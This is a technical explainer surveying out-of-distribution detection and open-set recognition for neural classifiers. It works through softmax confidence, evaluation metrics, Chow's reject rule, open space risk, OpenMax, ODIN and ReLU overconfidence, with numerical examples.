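# Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection: can a neural network tell that an input lies outside its training data?

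## What it means for an input to lie outside the training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. Open-set recognition is the related task of sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting those that belong to none of them. Both tasks exist because a classifier ordinarily assigns every input to one class from a fixed list, even when the input belongs to none of them. A diagnostic classifier, for example, will label a disease absent from its training set as one of the diseases on its list. Researchers call an input from the training source in-distribution (ID) and an input from any other source out-of-distribution (OOD). Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term "out-of-distribution detection" to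 2017, though statisticians had studied outliers for decades before.

### Why a softmax has no entry for "neither"

Suppose a neural network has learned to tell cats from dogs and someone shows it an airplane, an example that Li, Lu and colleagues use in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). The network processes the image layer by layer. The layer just before the output yields a vector of activations, the features. The output layer combines the features into one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. A function called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

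p(cat) = exp(z_cat) / (exp(z_cat) + exp(z_dog))

A cat-versus-dog classifier's probabilities sum to one whatever the image shows. If an image of an airplane gets a logit of 1 for cat and −2 for dog, the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 95%. Logits of −11 and −14 give the same 95%, because only the difference between them counts, so two very low scores cannot produce the answer "neither". The most uncertain output possible is 50–50, which is also the correct output for a blurred photograph that could be either animal.

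Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a small rise in one logit can change the probabilities a lot. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs can give an airplane lopsided logits, because training rewards only features that help separate the two classes, and an airplane may share some of them. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) argues most strictly that a classifier's outputs and features all depend on the assumption that the input is in-distribution (ID), so in principle they cannot settle whether it is. In practice they often help. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs tend to get lower top probabilities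 than correctly classified ones, often by enough to tell the two apart, though nothing in the training guarantees this difference.

The obvious remedy, a third class for "anything else", would need training examples of that class. Liang, Li and Srikant point out in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) that there can be infinitely many kinds of out-of-distribution input.

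### Four questions that often pass for one

"Does this input lie outside the training data?" can mean at least four things:

- Does it lie outside the support, the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce at all? An input outside the support has zero probability under that distribution.
- Does it come from a different distribution?
- Does it belong to a class that is missing from the model's list?
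- Will the model get it wrong?

For the airplane the answer is yes four times over, which is why the example hides the differences. Other inputs bring them out.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, take training data from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD data from a much narrower bell curve with the same mean. A bell curve gives every number some density, so nothing on the line lies outside the support. The narrow curve is still a different distribution. A single number near zero could have come from either, and the most anyone can state is a probability. Let α be the share of inputs that come from the OOD source, and LR the density of the input under the OOD source divided by its density under the training source. Bayes' rule then gives

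P(OOD | input) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α · LR))

Suppose the narrow curve has a standard deviation of 0.1. The likelihood ratio is then highest at zero, where it equals 10. If 1% of inputs come from the narrow curve, an input at zero still has only a 9% chance of being OOD. Even with the exact densities of both curves, a detector cannot correctly assign any input a higher chance than this.

A network can correctly label an input that comes from a different distribution than its training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test photographs in steps. The network still labelled one cat correctly at four times its original brightness, but mislabelled an unaltered photograph of a frog. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) gives a simpler example, in which each input is a pair of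 numbers drawn from standard normal distributions and the label depends only on the sign of the first. The pair (1, 1000) is extremely far from all the training data, yet a network that has learned to ignore the second number will label it correctly. The training data do not determine whether a detector should flag this pair.

An input can also belong to an unknown class without coming from a new source. *One Representation to Rule Them All* (Kvinge, Howland and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of dog photographs that includes a Labrador but has labels only for Newfoundlands and pugs. The paper calls the Labrador "out-of-support" because its class is missing from the "support set" of labelled examples, not because it has zero probability. If only the labelled photographs count as the training source, however, the Labrador is also OOD.

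| Input | Outside the support? | Different distribution? | Unknown class? | Model wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, cat-and-dog classifier | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cat at four times the brightness | unclear | yes | no | no |
| Unaltered frog that the network mislabels | no | no | no | yes |
| The pair (1, 1000) | strictly, no | almost certainly | no | no |
| Labrador from the partly labelled dog collection | no | no | yes | yes |

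Guérin and colleagues argue that only the last column matters for safety and that OOD detection is a sometimes poor proxy for it. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, and in at least half of their experiments with unknown classes it missed more than 7% of the model's errors because those errors occurred on ID inputs. They also object that OOD has no natural boundary. As the brightness in their test rose from normal to fourfold, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and there is no obvious step at which the images stop being ID. Whether the network gets an input wrong has a definite answer for every labelled input, though that answer applies only to that particular network and can change when someone retrains it.

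In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who build monitors for aircraft, further distinguish three checks: whether conditions match those the designers built the system for, whether the input differs from the training data, and whether the model is likely to fail on it. They argue that the OOD literature blurs the distinction between the last two.

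In most experiments, researchers avoid the difficulty by counting the held-out test images of the training dataset as ID and the images of some other dataset as OOD. The experiments therefore address the second question, and researchers usually choose the datasets so that the third has the same answer.

### Semantic and covariate shift, near and far

Yang and colleagues describe data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Covariate shift changes how inputs look, P(X), but not their correct labels, as when a model trained on photographs is given cartoons, or one trained on scans from one hospital is given scans from another hospital's scanner. Semantic shift introduces classes absent from training, which changes both P(Y) and P(X). Their formal condition for semantic shift is only that P(Y) differs between training and use. Read literally, this would include a change in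 the proportion of dogs to cats, but they mean new classes. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) calls covariate shift "distribution shift" and defines it more precisely as a change in the distribution of images that leaves the probability of each label given the image the same.

OOD detection usually targets semantic shift, because no answer on the model's list can be right. Researchers disagree about whether it should also target covariate shift. Most users would want a cat classifier to recognise cartoon cats, so a detector that rejects them is unhelpful. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a hospital may prefer a model that answers only on data exactly like its training data. Their looser definition covers both cases by counting an input as OOD if the model cannot, or should not, generalise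 to it. This is sensible, but it makes OOD depend partly on what the user wants. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, find the term so ambiguous that they split it into four (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions). They warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

Sorting real data into these categories requires care. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of document images, describes two test sets for classifiers trained on the collection. One has 1,002 documents that belong to the known categories but come from a new source, and the other has documents that fit none of those categories. Before the audit, other studies had used receipts and business cards as OOD examples, but the audit found receipts in the collection's "budget" category and business cards in "resume".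 Those studies therefore counted it as an error when a classifier correctly accepted a receipt as familiar. The researchers could not have known this, because the collection's creators had never published definitions of the categories.

Researchers also grade OOD inputs by difficulty, from near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, to far-OOD inputs, which clearly don't. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark suite, gives the standard example for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, are near-OOD, while digits, textures and scenery are far-OOD. The suite's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), described near-OOD as semantic shift alone and far-OOD as semantic shift plus an obvious covariate shift. A detector that responds only to unusual textures could therefore do well on far-OOD images. ImageNet's 1,000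 classes cover so much of the visible world that nearness in meaning is hard to judge. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the ImageNet split is based instead on how hard the images are to detect, so near-OOD images are harder than far-OOD images by definition.

Anomaly detection overlaps with these problems, but it treats the normal data as a single group, without sorting inputs into classes. It also looks for inputs that differ from the rest, which may be rare samples from the training distribution. In the terms of *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), if horses are normal, a zebra is an anomaly, a very unusual horse is an outlier, and a new breed of horse is a novelty. Many authors use these three terms interchangeably.

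Researchers disagree about how open-set recognition relates to OOD detection. Yang and colleagues hold that, for classification, they are the same problem tested by different conventions. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat open-set recognition as the special case in which new classes come from the same domain as the old ones. Open-set research has its own measure, open space risk, for the danger of giving known labels to inputs far from any training example.

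### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Almost every detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score is one number per input, such as the classifier's top probability, and a higher score means the input is more familiar. The detector accepts inputs that score above the threshold and flags the rest. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

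AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score separates ID from OOD inputs without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. For example, if three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3, the ID input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A score based on distance between features reached an AUROC of only 0.537, because the training task had not required a feature that separates dogs from cats.

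FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%. A score can have a high AUROC but a poor FPR95. In one test by Liang and colleagues, the plain top-probability score had an AUROC of 95.3% but still accepted 34.7% of the OOD images. Not all papers define FPR95 this way. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and reports the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake. This gives a different FPR95, but AUROC is the same under either convention.

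Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of correct alarms a user sees depends heavily on it. Suppose a detector receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. Its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and its FPR95 is a respectable 20%. The detector flags 80 of the 100 OOD inputs, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, or 495. Of its 575 alarms, 80 are correct, or about 14%.

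A better score would barely help at this threshold. With an FPR95 of zero, the detector would catch all 100 OOD inputs, but only 17% of its alarms would be correct, because the 495 false alarms would remain. If the detector caught 80 OOD inputs, the threshold would have to accept about 99.2% of ID inputs for half the alarms to be correct. FPR95 does not measure how many OOD inputs the detector would miss at that threshold.

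The general formula appears in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images. If π is the share of inputs that the detector should flag, TPR the fraction of those it does flag, and FPR the fraction of the others it flags by mistake, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where precision is the share of alarms that are right. (FPR here means false alarms, the reverse of its meaning in FPR95 as defined above.) At a π of 1%, nearly nine in ten alarms from the study's combined detector would be false. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured the effect with a single detector on three pools of data. Its precision was 1.00 and 0.91 on two pools made up mostly or wholly of true cases. On the third, where true cases were about one in ten, precision was 0.18, and the formula had predicted 0.177.

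Published tests seldom resemble the 1% case. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* uses one OOD input for every five ID inputs. At that ratio, 76% of the alarms from the detector in the example above would be correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already cautioned that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). AUPR depends on the mix of inputs in the test set, so it carries over to a hospital or a road only if OOD inputs are about as common there.

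## Early rejection rules and open-set recognition, 1970 to 2016

Long before deep learning, engineers had worked out when a classifier should reject an input instead of labeling it. Their rule deals with inputs that could belong to more than one known class, and a classifier that follows it can still assign a label with near certainty to an input unlike anything in its training data. Open-set recognition grew out of attempts to limit how far from its training data a classifier may apply a label.

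### Why ambiguity is not novelty

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rule for a classifier that may either answer or reject. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs t and a correct answer costs nothing. If the most probable class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should reject whenever

p < 1 − t

With t set to 0.1, the rule rejects every input whose top probability is below 90%. No other rule rejects fewer inputs for the same error rate.

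Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the fraction of inputs the rule rejects at each threshold, without knowing the inputs' true labels. This works because inputs with top probability p get the wrong label a fraction 1 − p of the time. Both results assume that every input belongs to one of the classifier's classes and that the probabilities are exact. If a cat-versus-dog classifier labels an airplane "cat" with 95% probability, Chow's calculation counts 0.05 errors instead of 1.

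This problem would remain even with exact probabilities. Suppose two equally common classes each produce a single number, drawn from bell curves centred on −1 and +1, both with standard deviation 1. The probability of the right-hand class given a number x is 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). At x = 0 this is 50%, and Chow's rule rejects the input. At x = 10 it is 99.9999998%, so the rule accepts, although 10 lies nine standard deviations from the nearer centre and both classes would almost never produce it. The probability is so high because it only compares the two classes with each other, and 10 is far less likely under the left-hand class than under the right-hand one.

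*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to predict, which it calls ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. More training data may not resolve ambiguity, because the classes themselves may overlap. Novelty arises where there was little or no training data. A novelty detector can run before the classifier as an independent filter, since it only has to compare the input with the training data, whereas ambiguity rejection needs the classifier's output.

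Conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels instead of one, can separate ambiguous inputs from novel ones. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, apply it to problems with two classes. The method gives the new input each label in turn, computes the share of examples seen so far that are then at least as strange as the input, and keeps the label if that share exceeds a chosen level ε. If both labels remain, the input counts as ambiguous, and if neither does, it counts as novel. When new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, the method drops the correct label at most a fraction ε of the time, so it outputs an empty set no more often than that. But it doesn't guarantee an empty set for an input from an unknown class, because that depends on how the user measures strangeness.

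### Open space risk and the 1-vs-Set machine

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues first formally defined the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They started from the support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time, which separates two sets of examples with a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. It gives every input on one side of the boundary the same label, however far that input lies from any example. In their illustration, a machine trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds labels a raccoon "dog" because the raccoon falls on the dogs' side.

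They first define how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

where the target classes are those the system has to identify. In one of their experiments a face-verification system knew 12 people and met 94 in testing, which gives 1 − √(24/106), or 52%. A test with no strangers has an openness of zero. The formula counts classes and ignores what they look like, so 82 strangers make the problem equally open whether or not they resemble the 12 known people.

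Open space is the region far from any training example, where there is no good basis for giving an input a known label. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere, let S be a large ball containing all the training examples of the class, and let O be the open space inside it. The open space risk is then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

or the fraction of the labelled volume that lies in open space. Suppose the data have two dimensions, the training examples fill a circle of radius 1, and S has radius 10. A classifier that labels everything on one side of a line through the centre has a risk of 1 − 1/100, or 0.99. With d dimensions the figure is 1 − (1/10)^d, which is practically 1 for the thousands of dimensions that image descriptors had at the time.

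Open-set recognition then means choosing the f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ · R_E(f)

where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets its weight. If R_O were the only term, the best classifier would accept a tiny region around a few examples and miss the rest of the class. With R_E alone, nothing would discourage the half-space that takes in the raccoon. Scheirer and colleagues present their ratio as one possible definition of the risk among several, partly because nobody knows how common the unknown classes are or where they lie.

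The integral is often too hard to compute, so their own method, the 1-vs-Set machine, uses a simpler substitute. It replaces the half-space with a slab, the region between two parallel planes:

1. Train an ordinary linear support vector machine, which gives every training example a score.
2. Put one plane at the lowest score of any example of the class and a parallel plane at the highest.
3. Move the planes inward or outward, one training example at a time, to reduce the sum of the slab's risk and the training error.
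4. Shift both planes a little further by amounts that the user sets.

The classifier assigns a new input to the class only if its score falls between the planes. If w is the width of the slab and w₊ is the width that just holds all the examples of the class, the main part of the slab's risk is w/w₊ + w₊/w. The first term grows as the slab widens and the second grows as it narrows, so the sum is smallest when the slab exactly fits the examples.

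A slab still extends infinitely in every direction parallel to its planes. The paper gives it an open space risk of zero, at least when S is very large, by dividing its volume by the volume of the whole ball. But the definition above divides by the labelled volume only, which gives a thin slab through the centre of the two-dimensional example a risk of about 0.9, down from 0.99.

The 1-vs-Set machine nevertheless did better than the ordinary linear machine in experiments. Scheirer and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs from Caltech 256 and took the negative test images from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. In the main test, each classifier learned one class from 70 images, with 14 images from each of five other classes as negatives. It then had to distinguish 30 images of its class from 435 images from 87 other classes. In the most open version of a related test,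 with only three negative classes in training, the 1-vs-Set machine made 8,129 fewer false positives in total than the linear machine. On faces, the two did about equally well when the test included no people absent from training, and the 1-vs-Set machine did better as such people were added.

The paper scores these tests by the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of the class's images that the classifier finds). Accuracy would have been misleading, because a classifier that finds only one of 100 true cases and raises no false alarms on 100,000 others is 99.9% accurate. The F-measures were low by the standards of ordinary tests, and Scheirer and colleagues call the machine only a first step.

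### OpenMax

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) extended the idea to deep networks. They argue that a threshold on the softmax probability rejects uncertain inputs, but that only a small fraction of unknown inputs are uncertain. Their replacement for the softmax, OpenMax, also takes into account how far an input's logits lie from those of typical examples of a class. They call the logits activations of the "penultimate layer" because they count the softmax as the last layer.

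1. For each class, average the logits of all the training images that the network classifies correctly. The mean for "hammerhead shark" has high values for other sharks and for whales too, and low ones for birds and baseballs.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the 20 largest, in the paper's tests). The Weibull is a standard model for extreme values. The fit gives a function F(d), which rises from 0 to 1 as the distance d passes through the range of the most extreme training images.
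3. For a new image, rank the classes by logit. Give the class at rank i, among the top α classes, the weight ω_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · F_i(d_i), where d_i is the image's distance from the mean of that class. All other classes keep a weight of 1.
4. Multiply each logit by its weight, and add up the amounts removed to make a logit for an extra class, "unknown".
5. Apply the softmax to all the classes including "unknown". Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the top probability is below a threshold.

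(The algorithm as printed in the paper has 1 − F where step 3 has F, which would cut the logits of the most familiar images the most. The accompanying text calls for F.)

For example, a network with three classes might give an image logits of 8, 3 and 1 for classes A, B and C, with α set to 3. If the image is far enough from the mean of class A for F to be 0.9, the weight of A is 1 − (2/3) × 0.9 = 0.4. In this example, the image is not unusually far from the mean of class B, so B keeps its full weight. Class C always keeps its full weight because it has the last rank.

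| Class | Logit | Weight | New logit | Softmax probability | OpenMax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 99.2% | 14.5% |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.7% | 11.9% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Unknown | – | – | 4.8 | – | 72.0% |

OpenMax moves 4.8 of A's 8 units to "unknown", and the logits still sum to 12. The result depends heavily on the weight. With a weight of 0.7, A would keep 89% of the probability and "unknown" would get only 4%.

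Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a widely used network that picks the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes about 57% of the time. They used 50,000 ordinary test images, 15,000 images from some 360 categories that ImageNet's organisers had dropped between 2010 and 2012, and 15,000 "fooling" images that Nguyen and colleagues had published in 2015. Nguyen's group had made the fooling images by evolving images or adjusting pixels step by step until a network was nearly certain of a chosen class, though most of them look nothing like that class to people.

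OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than a softmax with the best possible threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It handled 9,847 more correctly than the unmodified network, a limited success because that network rejects nothing and so gets all 30,000 unknown and fooling images wrong. The 1-vs-Set machine, applied to the same logits, reached an F-measure of 0.407, compared with 0.595 for OpenMax.

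OpenMax did particularly well on the fooling images because Nguyen's group had made them by raising one class's score without producing the pattern of other scores that normally goes with it. A real hammerhead image also gets high scores for other sharks, but a fooling image can get a high "hammerhead" probability partly by lowering the scores of other classes, which leaves its logits far from the class mean.

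Unknown classes that resemble known ones are harder to detect. A photograph of another large fish may produce nearly the same pattern as a known shark, only weaker, so OpenMax also keeps a threshold on the top probability. Fitting the Weibull to more than 20 distances made OpenMax reject more unknown images, but also more valid ones. Bendale and Boult suggest using a sample of unknown images to choose such settings, so OpenMax still relies on some assumptions about what the unknown will look like.

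### What the guarantee covers

Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open space risk. They argue that F rises with distance from a class mean, so the evidence for the class decreases as an input moves away, and a threshold then confines the class to a bounded region.

The proof doesn't account for negative logits. Suppose the three-class network gives an image logits of 5, −1,000 and −1,000, and the image is so far from every class mean that F is 1 for every class. The weights are then 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Class A's logit falls to 1.7, but the logit for "unknown" is two-thirds of 5 plus one-third of −1,000, or about −330, so OpenMax accepts the image as A with a probability of almost 1. It still accepts the image however far the two negative logits fall, so the region assigned to A is unbounded. The results on fooling images are encouraging, and perhaps no real image produces such logits,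 but the theorem needs a condition that excludes them.

Even with that condition, the guarantee would apply to distances between logits, not images. The definition of open space risk does not specify which space to measure distance in or how to measure it, and both choices matter. Bendale and Boult found that the angle between two vectors, a common measure of similarity, cannot bound the region by itself, because two vectors can point the same way and still be very far apart. They therefore combined angle with ordinary distance.

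Choosing the space in which to measure open space risk is the harder problem. The network from Section 1 that ignores the second of its two input numbers gives (1, 0) and (1, 1000) identical logits, so any rule that uses only the logits must accept both or neither. For this network, a bounded region of logits therefore corresponds to an unbounded set of inputs. Similarly, if an unknown fish produces the same activations as a known shark, a classifier that recognizes the shark will also call the fish a shark, however low the open space risk is in the space of logits.

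Three years after OpenMax, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019), several of whom had developed this formalism, wrote in *Learning and the Unknown* that open-set algorithms provably bound the risk from unknown classes but are "genuinely insufficient for handling unknown inputs", above all in deep networks. Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, report that many later methods dropped extreme-value scores because they were too complex to calculate, and that plain softmax scores with a threshold remained in wide use.

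### Training features for the unknown

If the features determine what a detector can detect, an obvious response is to train them with unknown classes in mind. From about 2017, researchers generated artificial images to represent unknown classes, including the "counterfactual" images of Neal and colleagues in 2018. In 2021, Zhou, Ye and Zhan instead trained "placeholders", which reserve room for classes absent from the training data.

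Other groups used reconstruction, expecting a network to redraw familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones. In a 2019 method described by Sun and Dong, Oza and Patel first train an encoder, which compresses the image, together with a classifier. They then freeze both and train a decoder to redraw the image well when given the correct class label and badly when given a wrong one. At test time, the decoder redraws the image once with each label, and the system rejects the image if even the smallest error is large.

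Much recent work concerns feature magnitude, the length of the feature vector, which tends to be smaller for unknown inputs. The logits are weighted sums of the features, so a short feature vector keeps the logits close together and the probabilities nearly even. Some training methods therefore collect images from outside the known classes and push their features towards zero, either directly or by training the network to be uncertain about them.

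van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, found that this can damage the known classes. They treat a system as two stages, a way of training the features and a way of scoring them afterwards, and they tested five of each in every combination. Their main measure averages the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly over all rates of wrongly accepted unknowns, so it also rises with ordinary accuracy.

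On small tests with four known classes, training with outside examples raised this measure by up to 5.9 percentage points. On ImageNet, the methods that manipulate magnitude had a smaller advantage when the outside examples were more like the known classes, and on the hardest test they mostly did worse than ordinary training. Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute this to magnitude collapse, in which pushing the features of an outside example towards zero also shrinks the features of the known class it resembles.

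They reproduced the effect with handwritten characters, using outside examples that closely resembled the digits 1 and 9. After training that manipulated magnitude, the systems accepted and correctly labelled between 58% and 89% of the 1s, depending on the combination, but more than 96% of the digits other than 1 and 9. No scoring method can repair this afterwards, because where the features of known and unknown inputs overlap, they no longer contain the information needed to separate them.

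The paper's remedy is to add an extra class for the outside examples. The network must assign them to that class with high confidence, which requires large differences between logits. Since training also keeps the weights small, the feature vectors have to stay long. On the ImageNet tests, the extra class combined with a scoring method that uses feature magnitude beat the other combinations. On the hardest test, such scoring added up to 8.3 percentage points for the network with the extra class, but lowered the result by as much as 1.2 points after training that had manipulated magnitude. The small tests did not reveal this because their outside examples hardly resembled the known classes.

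## Using the classifier's own confidence, 2016 to 2019

Hendrycks and Gimpel left the classifier unchanged, including the softmax that OpenMax replaced, and used the top class's probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as the familiarity score. The MSP is a post-hoc detector, meaning that it works on an already trained model without retraining. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a baseline that is not easy to beat, and Li and colleagues called it highly competitive in 2025.

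### Misleading values in a useful order

The MSP is a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right, but a detector only needs it to be higher for in-distribution inputs than for out-of-distribution ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave random noise a top probability of 91%, but it usually gave real digits an even higher one, so the AUROC for digits against noise was 0.90.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the score on images, text and speech:

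| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean top probability on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 0.85 | 92% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.95 | 62% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 | 65% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 0.80 | 81% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 0.61 | 93% |
| English speech | The same speech with street noise | 1.00 | 52% |
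| English speech | Chinese speech | 0.85 | 64% |

The two newspaper rows come from a network that labels each word with its part of speech. The detector was not much better than guessing on weblogs, which read more like newspapers than tweets do.

The speech results depended on how much the noise harmed the network. Background noise more than doubled the errors of the recogniser in the table, and the MSP detected the noisy recordings almost perfectly. A different speech network was much more robust, with an error rate of 29.7% on clean recordings and 30.4% on distorted ones, and its MSP reached an average AUROC of only 0.80. Hendrycks and Gimpel raised this to 0.97 with an extra module that tries to reconstruct the input and learns to tell clean recordings from artificially noisy ones. The distorted recordings were therefore detectable, but the top probability did not reflect this well. This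 may be acceptable to a user who only wants to catch errors, since the distortion caused few additional ones.

### ODIN

ODIN, the method that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, also works on a trained network. It changes how the detector computes the score:

1. Divide all the logits f by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The score is the top probability, S(x; T) = exp(f_top(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T).
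2. Change every pixel value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).
3. Run the altered image x̃ through the network and compare S(x̃; T) with the threshold.

If the detector accepts the image, the network classifies the original version, so ODIN does not affect accuracy on accepted images.

The effect of temperature is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a network with four classes sees a real dog, which looks somewhat like a cat and nothing like a vehicle, and then an unfamiliar object that happens to get one high logit:

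| Image | Logits (dog, cat, car, truck) | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10, 8, 0, 0 | 88.1% | 25.138% |
| Unfamiliar object | 10, 4, 4, 4 | 99.3% | 25.113% |

At T = 1 the dog gets the lower score because of its close runner-up. At T = 1,000 the softmax is almost flat, but the dog now scores higher. Liang and colleagues show that at high temperatures the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 7.3 for the dog and 6 for the object. They found the same pattern in real images, where the lower logits tend to be more spread out for CIFAR-10 images than for OOD images. Raising T beyond about 100 helped little further. At such temperatures the score has little meaning as a probability, and some later detectors, such as energy scores, use the logits directly.

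The change to the pixels helps for a different reason. For a small ε,

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient over all pixels. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images with the same score, so the same step raises the ID scores more. They don't derive this from theory, and a step that is too large makes detection worse.

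For DenseNet, an image network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on crops of photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and from 33.6% to 3.8% on scaled-down photographs of scenes. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs in 100 other classes, the FPR95 fell only from 57.1% to 47.2%. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 supplied the outside images, the FPR95 fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%.

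These figures also depend on tuning with examples of the OOD data. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 of its images and tested on the rest. They then checked whether settings chosen on one dataset worked on another. Settings chosen on random noise gave the same FPR95 of 4.3% on the Tiny ImageNet crops, but those chosen on crops of scenes raised the FPR95 on scaled-down Tiny ImageNet images from 7.5% to 14.9%.

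In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) instead chose ODIN's settings once, using a large general collection of small images. With a different network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.967 against photographs of house numbers, and from 0.873 to 0.875 against CIFAR-100. With a network trained on house numbers, it lowered the AUROC against smoothed noise from 0.964 to 0.827. ODIN's large gains therefore do not seem to extend to every network and every kind of OOD input.

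In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) change the image in the opposite direction, to lower the classifier's confidence. Their method, PRO, searches near each image for the lowest confidence, because small changes tend to reduce confidence more on OOD images. They report that PRO was the leading post-hoc method for small models on the OpenOOD benchmark.

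### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that some overconfidence is unavoidable in networks built from linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common design. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. These networks divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

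Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never return to it, and since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. For almost any x, no two classes share the highest rate, so the gap between the top logit and every other logit grows without limit, and the top probability tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical linear functions (apart from the constants) in a region, a condition that an ordinarily trained network is very unlikely to violate.

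Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.5 times the distance d from the origin. The confidence is then

1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 · d))

or 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. Raising the temperature to 1,000 does not prevent this. It only moves the point at which the confidence reaches 99.3% from a distance of 10 to a distance of 10,000.

A radial basis function network, by contrast, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from its training data. Each logit is a weighted sum of functions that peak at the training examples and fade with distance, so far from all the examples the logits approach zero.

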